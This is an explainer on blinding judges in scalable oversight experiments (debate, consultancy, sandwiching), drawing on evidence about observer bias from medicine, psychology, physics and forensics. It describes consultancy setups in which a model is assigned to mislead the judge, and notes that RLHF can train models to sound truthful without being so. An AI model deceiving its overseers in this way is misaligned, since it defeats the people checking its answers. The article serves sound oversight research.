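# Blinding Human Judges in Scalable Oversight Experiments

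## How oversight experiments work and what their judges must not know

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people supervising them. Researchers study it with experiments in which a person, the judge, tries to answer a hard question correctly after hearing from one or more better-informed parties. These parties are usually language models, and they sometimes argue for a wrong answer. If judges are still right more often than they would be alone, the procedure has extracted reliable information from an unreliable source.

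That conclusion holds only if the judge had no other way of knowing the answer. A judge who already knew it, or who noticed that the lying party always took longer to reply, would score just as well, but the experiment would not have measured oversight. Blinding means keeping such facts from the people they could influence.

This kind of oversight is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers people prefer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. The proposed remedies remain mostly experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated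 AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in much the same position as a judge in one of these experiments.

### The 2018 and 2021 proposals

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards each agent for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge only has to decide the one small point to which the debate narrows. Experiments are needed to find out whether people judge well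 enough for this to work, but in 2018 there were few AI systems more capable than people to test it with. Irving and colleagues suggested showing the debaters something the judge cannot see, so that their extra knowledge stands in for greater ability. In their small test, the debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels. They trained the classifier beforehand and then kept it fixed, because training it alongside the debaters would have given it access to the correct answers, which debate is supposed to work without.

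The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In their design, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, who only score the result at the end.

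### One question under four protocols

Suppose a dam leaked in 1987, and the question is whether the leak started at a worn gate seal or in the rock under the foundation. A 400-page engineering report shows that it was the rock. The judge is a schoolteacher who has never seen the report, and the informed party is a language model with the full text.

In a **debate**, the experimenters run two copies of the model and toss a coin to decide which copy defends which answer. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. One quotes a dye test that traced the water through the rock, and the other quotes an inspector's complaint about the seal. In the next round, the first debater points to an entry showing that the leak continued after a crew replaced the seal in March. The teacher then chooses an answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads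 to More Truthful Answers*, ran three rounds of at most 150 words per argument, with software that marked which quotations matched the source. Michael and colleagues let the judge question the debaters and decide when to stop. In both studies one debater always had to defend the wrong answer, whereas the 2018 proposal let the two agents choose their answers, and even choose the same one.

**Consultancy** removes the opponent. A coin toss decides which answer a single copy of the model will defend, so the model defends the correct answer half of the time. If it must defend the seal, it quotes the inspector and leaves out the dye test. The teacher can ask questions, but must think to ask how the engineers traced the water. Michael and colleagues introduced this protocol as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model deliberately misleads the judge in half of all sessions. They chose even odds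 so that the judge would start from the same position as in a debate, and they doubled the consultant's length limit so that each round would contain as much argument as a round of debate.

In **open consultancy** the model picks the answer it argues for. It will probably argue that the leak started in the rock, because the report says so. If it argues for a wrong answer, it does so because it chose wrongly, not because it was assigned that answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that their consultant picked correctly on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, on 84% of text questions without such a source, and on 71% of questions with images. They used their existing ordinary consultancies for this, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.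 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses a consultancy that does not force the model to argue for false answers, on the grounds that this makes the comparison with debate cleaner.

A **sandwiching** experiment would give the teacher much more freedom. The teacher could ask the model the question in five different ways, look for contradictions and request page references, but could not call an engineer or consult anything an engineer had written. Dam engineers would then score the teacher's final answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the outcome as a gap, meaning how far the result under non-expert supervision falls short of the result under expert supervision. In practice, researchers often replace the engineers with an answer key, as Bowman and colleagues did in 2022. Sandwiching is a design for a whole experiment, so it can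 contain any of the other protocols. Michael and colleagues call their debate study a variant of it, and Kenton and colleagues regard the conversations in the 2022 experiment as close to open consultancy.

### Known answers and judge accuracy

All of these experiments need questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Without an answer key, nobody could tell whether a judge had been helped or fooled. If the judge also knows the answer, experimenters learn nothing about the protocol from a correct verdict. This makes the experiments somewhat artificial, since no person can answer the questions that matter most for oversight. Experimenters imitate that situation by dividing the knowledge among different people, most often by using a reading task and never showing the judge the text. They also measure how accurate judges are without help, because their accuracy with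 help would otherwise be hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues gave some judges only the question and the possible answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people what they believed before showing them a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the key. In consultancy it depends on which answer the consultant defends:

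accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of sessions in which the consultant defends the correct answer, h is the judge's accuracy in those sessions, and d is the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong answer. In ordinary consultancy p is one half, so Khan and colleagues take the plain average of h and d, reasoning that the judge does not know the consultant's intention. With GPT-4 as the consultant, for example, judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right in 74% of honest sessions and 87% of dishonest ones, for an overall accuracy of 80%.

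A judge who believes everything the consultant says has an h of 1 and a d of 0, so the formula gives an accuracy of p. That is 50% in ordinary consultancy, the same as guessing. In open consultancy with the 88% consultant of Kenton and colleagues, the same judge would score 88% without evaluating any arguments. Raw scores from the two protocols therefore cannot be compared directly. For the same reason, a hint about the model's reliability would help a judge in open consultancy a great deal.

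Accuracy does not distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded verdict, so Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities. They scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that penalty, a judge gets 0 for being certain and right, −1 for answering 50%, and about −3.3 for giving the correct answer only a 10% chance. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy judges would have scored better by answering 50% at the start, even though 74% of their verdicts were correct.

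### What to hide, and from whom

The term "blinding" comes from medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, defines it as withholding information about treatments from people whom that information might influence. In a trial, the hidden fact is usually who received which treatment. An oversight experiment has several facts to hide, so it helps to specify both who is blinded and to which fact. Saying only that the teacher was blind is incomplete, because the teacher may not know why the dam leaked but still know which company's model is talking.

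A fact only needs to stay hidden for as long as knowing it could affect the result. Michael and colleagues showed everyone the correct answer after the verdict so that judges could learn from their mistakes. Because the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another about the same story, they let each participant judge only one question per story.

Lang and Stroup (*Who knew?*, 2020) recommend that every blinded clinical trial include a table of who was blind to what. The equivalent table for an oversight experiment has to cover the people who run the study as well as the judge. The session host gives judges their instructions and answers their questions. The annotator reads transcripts afterwards and labels the reasons for wrong verdicts. The analyst does the statistics. "Arm" means the group or condition, such as debate or consultancy.

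| Person | Correct answer | Which side is honest | Model identity | Arm | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Hide until verdict | Hide until verdict | Hide | Cannot hide: one speaker or two | Hide |
| Debater or consultant | May know | May know | May know | Cannot hide: an opponent or none | Hide |
| Session host | Hide | Hide | Hide | Cannot hide if the host sees the session | Hide |
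| Annotator of errors | May know | May know | Hide | Cannot hide: the transcript shows it | Hide |
| Analyst | May know | May know | Hide behind codes | Hide behind codes | May know |

The hardest thing to hide from judges is which arm they are in, because they can see whether there are one or two speakers. Experimenters can still keep judges from learning that another arm exists, and a judge who sees only one protocol can't compare it with another. Carro and colleagues had each participant evaluate a single debate, mainly to stop one debate from affecting the next. The arm is easier to hide when the only difference is which model debates, since the judge may not notice any difference.

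Debaters and consultants are supposed to be well informed, and one that has the dam report can work out whether it is defending the wrong answer. The danger is that the judge learns this from something other than the argument. In ordinary consultancy, the judge may know the odds of the coin toss but not its result. What debaters know about the judge can matter too. Carro and colleagues did not tell debaters what the judge believed beforehand, while Michael and colleagues showed debaters the judge's current probabilities throughout. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but debaters who can see the judge's doubts can tailor their arguments to them.

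A host doesn't need to know the answer or which debater is honest, so there is little reason to reveal either. The annotator does need the answer, because deciding whether the honest debater overlooked the best evidence requires knowing which debater was honest. Neither the annotator nor the judge needs to know what the experimenters hope to find, but small research teams find it difficult to keep this from them. Of the 19 people who served as both debaters and judges for Michael and colleagues, six belonged to the research team, and the team also labelled the errors itself. Lang and Stroup ask authors to report such double roles.

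The analyst usually knows the hypothesis, often having helped to write it, but can be kept from knowing which numbers belong to which arm. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that analysts who know the groups may pick favourable outcomes or find reasons to drop inconvenient participants. If the arms are labelled A and B until the analysis is final, the analyst cannot tell which choices would favour the hypothesis.

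### Blinding, random assignment and the information gap

Two other features of these experiments are easy to mistake for blinding. One is random assignment, in which chance decides which judges go to which arm, or which answer a consultant defends. It prevents the experimenters from steering, say, the most careful judges into the debate arm. This works only if whoever enrols the judges cannot foresee the next assignment, a precaution called allocation concealment. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that allocation concealment is always possible, whereas blinding, which protects the assignment after it is made, sometimes is not.

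The other is the information gap between judge and expert. The teacher has not read the report, which makes the teacher a plausible stand-in for a person supervising a more knowledgeable system. Kenton and colleagues distinguish this from a gap in capability, where both sides see the same material but the model is better at reasoning about it. An experiment does not need an information gap. Carro and colleagues used no hidden text and relied on the difference between a strong model and members of the public who knew little about the subject. Their judges still had to be unaware of the correct answer.

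Any of these features can fail while the others hold. Imagine that a coin decides the consultant's side and the teacher has never seen the report, but the screen always lists the correct answer first. A teacher who spots the pattern can ignore the arguments, even though random assignment and the information gap are both intact. Now imagine that the order is random too, but the host sends the keenest volunteers to the debate arm. Each judge is blind to the answer, but the comparison between debate and consultancy is still worthless because the judges in the two arms differed from the start.

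The label "double-blind" would not help a reader detect either failure. Its meaning is unsettled even in medicine. Lang and Stroup cite a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different accounts of which groups a double-blind trial blinds, and they count 11 groups that a trial could blind, which makes 55 possible pairs. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports 18 different combinations of blinded people among 200 trials described as double-blind. In an oversight experiment, the label also leaves out which facts were hidden. It is more informative to write that the judges did not know the correct answer or the model's name until they had given their verdicts, and that the person who labelled their errors knew both.

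## What blinding has been shown to change in other sciences

Most of the evidence on the effects of blinding comes from outside AI. Psychologists, medical researchers and biologists have compared people who knew a critical fact with people who did not, sometimes while both observed the same subjects. Those who knew often got results closer to what they expected or hoped for. The size of the effect is disputed, especially in medicine, where a large 2020 study found no clear average effect.

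### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, was exhibiting a horse, Hans, that seemed able to read, count, do sums and name musical notes. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot, seven times if the answer was seven. Investigators had looked for deliberate tricks and found none. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (English translation 1911) describes the tests he then ran with the psychologist Carl Stumpf.

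Pfungst tested Hans in a tent to keep out distractions, and befriended the horse so that von Osten did not have to ask the questions. He then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, he showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of the 49 tests where nobody present could see the card, and in 98% of the 42 tests where the questioner knew the number. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test so that fatigue could not explain the failures. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the total, he got 29 of 31.

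Even these precautions sometimes failed. Hans got 4 of 14 right when asked which weekday certain dates fell on. His keeper was present and knew the answers to those four. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, Hans failed.

The horse evidently needed something from a person who knew the answer. Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and stood to one side. Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. An earlier pair of blinders had been too small, and in about a third of the tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered around them. Von Osten had counted such cases as blind, which made it look as if the horse did not need to see anyone.

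Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent very slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Other successful questioners made the same movements, and so did Pfungst himself. People watching Pfungst noticed the movements only if they knew what to look for.

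### Expectations without a right answer

Hans's questioners gave away something they knew. In 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode tested whether an expectation alone could have a similar effect. They gave twelve students five rats each to run through a simple maze. Half of the students believed their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half believed theirs had been bred to be bad at them. In fact all the rats were ordinary and had been assigned at random. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) reports that the students with the supposedly gifted rats recorded better performance.

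That result could mean that the students handled the promising rats better, so those rats learned faster, or that the students scored them more generously. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, used a design that can distinguish between these explanations. They tried to replicate a well-known 1996 finding by John Bargh and colleagues that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working on word puzzles containing words about old age. In the original study, the person holding the stopwatch did not know which puzzles a student had done, but the experimenter who handed them out may well have known.

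Doyen and colleagues first repeated the experiment with 120 students. Hidden infrared sensors timed the walk, and the puzzles came in sealed envelopes so that the experimenters could not see which version a student had. The effect disappeared, with students taking 6.27 seconds after the old-age words and 6.39 seconds after neutral ones.

For a second experiment, the researchers recruited ten new experimenters, who tested 50 students. The researchers persuaded half of the experimenters that the old-age words would make people walk slower and the other half that the words would make people walk faster. Each experimenter's first participant was an actor who behaved as that experimenter had been led to expect. This time the experimenters could easily tell who had received which words, and they timed the students with stopwatches while the sensors also timed them.

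| Experimenter expected | Timed by | After old-age words | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The sensors confirmed that students walked more slowly when their experimenters expected them to. Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded a difference of 0.63 seconds that the sensors did not detect, so only the measurement had changed. Expectations can therefore distort a result by changing either the subjects' behaviour or its measurement, and an objective instrument prevents only the second. All the experimenters followed a strict script, which prevented neither effect. Only five experimenters held each belief, so the exact effect sizes deserve little weight.

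### Two assessors for the same patient

Medicine offers far more data. In many trials, an assessor who may know which patients received the new treatment judges whether they have improved. Some trials have both a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge each patient. Because the patients and treatments are the same, a systematic difference between the two sets of judgements is evidence of observer bias, the tendency for judgements to shift towards what the assessor hopes or expects.

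Suppose 100 patients receive a new wound dressing and 100 receive the usual one. A blinded assessor finds 40 unhealed wounds in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds of a wound not healing are 40 to 60 with the new dressing and 50 to 50 with the usual one, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.67. A ratio below 1 favours the new dressing. An unblinded assessor looks at the same wounds but calls ten doubtful ones in the new-dressing group healed. The odds in that group become 30 to 70, and the odds ratio falls to 0.43. Researchers measure the bias by dividing the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one, which gives 0.64 here. If both assessors had found the same effect, the result would be 1.

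*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors across 21 trials with 4,391 patients. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% (a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64). In the typical trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded ones in both groups, but the shortfall was 35% among patients who received the experimental treatment and 18% among the controls. Their optimism would not have mattered if it had applied equally to both groups. The results varied greatly between trials, and in some of them the unblinded assessors were more pessimistic than the blinded ones.

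A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients. The trials measured outcomes on a scale, such as the severity of wrinkles or of Parkinson's disease. Unblinded assessors reported effects 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did. The blinded assessors found an average effect of 0.34, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated it by 68%, although the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 230%.

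The most biased trial in that review compared two wrinkle fillers. Blinded investigators who looked at photographs found an advantage of 0.47 standard deviations for the new filler, while the treating investigator, who examined the patients in person, found an advantage of 1.57. Other research had shown that observers using the same wrinkle scale agree closely. Blinding is therefore still needed when assessors agree, because they may all be hoping for the same result.

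The wrinkle trial also shows a weakness of this evidence, because its blinded and unblinded assessors did not look at the same thing. In the ten trials where the two groups of assessors used different methods, the average gap between them was 0.30 standard deviations. In the six where both used the same method, it was 0.09, with an interval that includes zero. These subgroups are too small to prove that the use of photographs, rather than knowledge of the treatment, caused the difference, but some of the overall gap of 0.23 may have nothing to do with blinding.

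Knowing the treatment may affect patients' own reports even more. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021) cites a review in which patients who knew their treatment reported effects 0.56 standard deviations larger than blinded patients did. Patients who knew they were in the control group were also more likely to drop out.

### The MetaBLIND study and newer analyses

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reached a very different result. The study, known as MetaBLIND, covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools several trials of similar treatments. Within each meta-analysis, it compared trials that used blinding with trials that did not. For blinding assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, which means no exaggeration on average. For blinding patients who reported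 their own outcomes, it was 0.91, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.34, which is compatible with a large bias in either direction.

Unlike the earlier reviews, MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which can differ in much besides blinding. For example, trials with blinded assessors were more likely to have concealed the random assignment properly. But as Moustgaard and colleagues point out, this should have made the unblinded trials look worse, so it does not easily explain why the two groups looked the same. Errors in classifying the trials may be a better explanation, since they would shrink any real difference between the groups. The researchers often had to infer who was blind from a label such as "double-blind", and they counted trials with unclear reporting as unblinded. Too few trials gave definite information about blinding for them to repeat the analysis on those alone.

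Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, suggest another reason. Researchers may blind a trial when they see a high risk of bias and skip blinding when the risk is low. The unblinded trials would then be the ones that needed blinding least. Biases in opposite directions may also cancel out when results are averaged. For example, a conscientious assessor who knows the treatment may overcompensate by rating it too low.

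The outcomes also differed in subjectivity. In the 2012 review, 17 of the 21 trials scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of subjectivity, while in MetaBLIND only 8 of the 46 meta-analyses used to study assessors had highly subjective outcomes. An earlier analysis of separate trials, presented by Sterne (2012), fits the idea that bias is larger for subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.75 for subjective outcomes and 0.91 for objective ones. Within MetaBLIND, however, the estimates shifted slightly in the opposite direction, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective. Both reviews by Hróbjartsson and colleagues found larger bias in the more subjective trials, but neither found a statistically clear link with subjectivity. The medical data therefore do not firmly establish that bias depends on how much judgement an outcome requires, though the idea is plausible.

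Pitre and colleagues combined 47 studies of blinding, including MetaBLIND, and concluded that trials without blinded assessors probably overstate benefits, though modestly. They also write that comparisons within trials showed larger effects than comparisons between trials. For assessors of yes-or-no outcomes, however, their pooled figures for the two kinds of comparison are almost the same.

| Source | What it compared | Outcome | Estimate (95% interval) |
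|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012 | Two assessors, same trial | Yes or no, mostly subjective | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2013 | Two assessors, same trial | Subjective scale | −0.23 SD (−0.40 to −0.06) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Separate trials | Subjective | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Two assessors, same trial | Yes or no | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
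| Pitre and colleagues | Separate trials | Yes or no | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |

A ratio below 1, or a negative difference in standard deviations (SD), means the treatment looked better without blinding. Other reviews are similarly mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports a ratio of 1.01 from four studies that compared separate trials and combined subjective with objective outcomes. It also lists a within-trial estimate of 0.73 for outcomes measured as the time until an event. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (2018) compared separate trials in dentistry and oral health and found effects 0.19 SD larger where patients and assessors were not both blind.

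On this evidence, the 2012 review's estimate of 36% is probably too high for trials in general, but MetaBLIND's null result has not held up as a general finding either. Despite that result, Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that researchers keep blinding their trials. An average is also a poor guide to any one experiment, where the assessor may be neutral or may have spent years working on the treatment.

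### Biology

Blinding is less common in biology than in medicine. Holman and colleagues found 93 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not, and 83 of the pairs reported enough data to compare. The unblinded experiment had the larger effect in 53 of those 83, and after statistical adjustment the unblinded effects were about 27% larger. The researchers extracted the effect sizes blind, so their own expectations should not have influenced the figures.

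They also used software to search thousands of papers across the life sciences. Papers on blinded experiments had a smaller share of statistically significant results, but a separate analysis of exact p-values found no difference. All of this evidence is correlational, so something other than blinding could explain the differences. For instance, the unblinded experiments in the matched pairs tended to be smaller, and small studies often publish inflated effects for other reasons.

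Direct comparisons are rare in research on laboratory animals. *Reporting animal research* (2020), a commentary on the field's main reporting guidelines, cites evidence that omitting safeguards such as randomisation and blinding can inflate effects by 30% to 45%, but this range does not isolate the contribution of blinding. According to the commentary, researchers who cannot blind a whole experiment can always do some stages of it blind.

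### Blind analysis in physics

Observer bias can enter during analysis as well as data collection. Analysts must decide which measurements to discard, how to correct for faulty equipment and when to stop looking for mistakes. They will probably check everything again if a result disagrees with a famous earlier value, but may stop if it agrees. Even honest analysts will then catch errors that push the result away from the expected value more often than errors that push it towards that value.

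Particle physicists and cosmologists often hide the result from themselves until they have settled how to analyze the data, a practice called blind analysis. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) describes several versions. In one, a computer adds a secret constant to the quantity being measured. If the data give 10.3 and the constant is 2.7, the team sees 13.0 and cannot tell whether the result confirms the theory. The team can still do most of its work. For example, if one half of the data gives 13.0 and the other half gives 14.1, the constant can't explain the gap because it is the same in both, so the team can look for the cause. Once they have agreed on the method and written it down, they remove the constant and publish the result, whatever it is.

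A search for a rare event needs a different form of blinding. The team hides the region of the data where a signal would appear, chooses its selection rules using simulations and the surrounding data, and looks at the hidden region only at the end. Otherwise, analysts could adjust the rules one event at a time until a signal appeared or vanished.

Physicists can also plant false signals. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which search for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake wave to the detectors' data. Their colleagues found it, spent months analysing it and drafted a paper before they opened a sealed envelope to learn whether the signal was real.

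Blind analysis hides the totals from the analyst, but it cannot fix bad data, such as readings from a faulty detector or verdicts from a debate judge who has seen the answer. The case for the method rests more on reasoning than on controlled comparisons like those in medicine. Still, it takes little effort and suits any study in which the analyst has choices to make, including a comparison of judge accuracy between debate and consultancy.

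### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic examiners cannot do their job without some of the information that might bias them. To decide whether a suspect left a DNA sample, an examiner eventually has to look at the suspect's DNA profile. But the examiner does not need to know whether the suspect has confessed, or to see the suspect's profile before working out what the crime-scene sample contains.

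In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed how much such context can matter. They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier, without revealing this. They told the experts that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had matched the wrong man. Three experts now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one stood by the earlier match. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, and experts sometimes contradict themselves without any prompting. But each expert was compared with his or her own earlier judgment, so differences in skill between experts cannot explain the reversals.

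In 2008 the DNA expert Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a remedy that they called sequential unmasking. It controls the order in which an examiner receives information:

1. The examiner interprets the crime-scene sample alone and records which genetic markers are present, which are doubtful and what combinations could explain them.
2. The examiner then sees the profiles of people whose DNA would be there anyway, such as the victim.
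3. The suspect's profile comes last, and the examiner compares it with the interpretation already on file.

The order matters most for faint or mixed samples. An examiner who has already seen the suspect's profile may read a faint blip as a real marker because the suspect has it, and dismiss a similar blip that the suspect lacks. A written record of the first interpretation lets anyone see whether it changed afterwards. Later versions of the procedure, for fingerprints and other evidence, let examiners revise their first reading if they document the change. A case manager who knows the whole file usually has to decide what to release and when, which is an extra burden for a small laboratory.

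The same method would suit the annotator who labels judges' errors in an oversight experiment. The annotator could first describe how the judge reasoned, and only then learn the correct answer and decide what went wrong.

### How an oversight judge compares

*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (2013), on ant behaviour, lists conditions that make observations prone to bias, including a poorly defined variable, a subject that is hard to perceive, a need for subjective assessment and an observer with an interest in the result. The experiments with Hans and the walking students add another condition, personal contact, through which a person's knowledge or expectations can reach the subject.

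Scoring seems much less open to bias when a judge picks one of two answers, because a fixed key determines whether the choice is right. A hopeful experimenter cannot mark a wrong answer as right in the way that an unblinded doctor can declare a doubtful wound healed. The inflated figures from medical assessors therefore do not apply to the scoring of these experiments. They are more relevant to sandwiching experiments in which experts grade a free-form answer, and to annotators who classify errors.

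But the judge is a subject as well as an observer, because the experiment measures the judge's behaviour. This puts the judge in the same position as Hans or the students in the corridor. Hans's sums also had fixed answers, and anyone could count his taps. Objective scoring accurately recorded that he was right 98% of the time, but this was not evidence that he could read.

The other conditions apply to the judge to varying degrees. Weighing two conflicting arguments about a text one has never read is highly subjective, so a small hint can tip the decision. The judge may have strong expectations if they belong to the research team or know that the study is meant to show that debate works. Such a judge might read debates more carefully than consultancies, much as the students may have handled the rats they thought promising with more care. Personal contact with the host is easier to limit,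 because a host who communicates only through a fixed script on a screen cannot cue the judge by nodding. Doyen and colleagues' results suggest, however, that a script is not enough when the host is in the room. The judge also has to interact for the whole session with the debaters, who know or can work out which answer is right.

In medicine, observer bias usually favours the new treatment, whereas a leaked answer raises judges' accuracy under any oversight protocol. Leaks distort a comparison between two protocols when they are more common in one than the other. Suppose judges would get 70 of 100 questions right under both debate and consultancy, but a cue gives away the answer in 10 of the debate sessions. Judges would have got about 7 of those 10 right anyway, so the cue adds about 3 correct verdicts. Debate would then appear to lead by 73% to 70%, although the protocols are equally good.

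## Keeping the correct answer from the judge

A judge can learn the correct answer in many ways, such as reading the source beforehand, remembering a related question from last week, or asking a chatbot while the debaters are still writing. Experimenters guard against this by choosing where the questions come from, who judges them, which judge gets which question, and what outside help judges can use.

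### Hidden texts, specialist subjects and new questions

Experimenters can keep the correct answer from judges by asking about a text the judges never see. Many of these experiments use QuALITY (Pang et al., 2022), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Pang and colleagues tested the questions on two groups of readers, one with 45 seconds to look at the text and one with unlimited time. Oversight researchers keep only the questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong and every unhurried reader got right. Such questions have a clear answer, but a person needs the text to find it. Each question has four possible answers, and the experimenters keep the correct one and the wrong one that the unhurried readers found most tempting.

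Short detective stories also work as the hidden text. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), each of the 369 participants read one debate about which of two suspects was guilty, without having read the story.

The text has to stay completely hidden from the judges. In two experiments from 2022, Parrish and colleagues let judges skim the QuALITY story for 90 seconds, and found that short debates did not make the judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that the judges may have learned more from skimming than from the debaters, and so gave the debaters little attention.

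Hiding a text from judges makes it easy to ensure that they don't know the answer, and a new story does the same for the next question. But this creates only an information gap, whereas a person overseeing a superhuman chemist might not understand the work even with all the data. Debaters can also quote the passage that settles the question, but Michael and colleagues point out that some kinds of knowledge, such as an expert's trained intuition, may have no such passage.

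Questions from a specialist subject come closer to real oversight, because the judge lacks understanding as well as facts. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Before seeing any arguments, their groups of human judges were right between 41% and 52% of the time, about what guessing would give. But with a real subject, experimenters can't be sure that a judge knows nothing about it, and many judges will at least have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment with claims about COVID-19 in which judges could not see the scientific articles behind the claims but still had their own memories of the pandemic.

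The third option is to write new questions or alter old ones. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) did both in specialist subjects. An expert wrote new questions about translating Lojban, an invented language. For contract law, evidence law and surgery, the researchers altered existing material so that participants could not find the answer by searching for the question word for word. The researchers could then let participants research each question online for about 20 minutes, as a real supervisor might.

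Writing new questions takes up experts' time, and the questions stay new only until someone publishes them. They are also less realistic in that a real supervisor may well find an existing answer to the same question, and altering the question removes that possibility.

### The 2023 debate study

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment at New York University from February to August 2023. Their results for AI speakers are for GPT-4, which later models have surpassed, but their precautions against answer leakage are still a useful example.

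The questions came from QuALITY and were about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. Because they were fiction, general knowledge was almost no help to the judge. The researchers left out questions that the judge could answer from a sentence or two of context, since a debater could have settled them with a single quotation.

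The 19 participants were six members of the research team, 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, and a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. Usually two or three of them read each story and argued about it, and the others judged. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, and the group discussed a story only after all of its debates were over.

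The judge first saw the question and two answers, and estimated the probability that each was correct. In a debate, each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software marked genuine quotations and showed the judge both speeches at the same time, so that response time could not reveal which debater was lying. Judges also lost points for each extra round, which helped limit how much of the story they saw, because in an endless debate the debaters could have quoted all of it. On average, human debaters revealed 3.5% of the story and human consultants 5.8%.

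Judges' initial probabilities suggest that these precautions worked. In 91% of debates, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, and in 97%, between 35% and 65%. But a judge who feels ignorant may still guess better than chance. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues with questions from the same dataset, people who saw only the question and two answers guessed right 60% of the time, probably because the wording of the answers hinted at which was correct.

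The study produced 413 sessions. All the judges were human.

| Speakers | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
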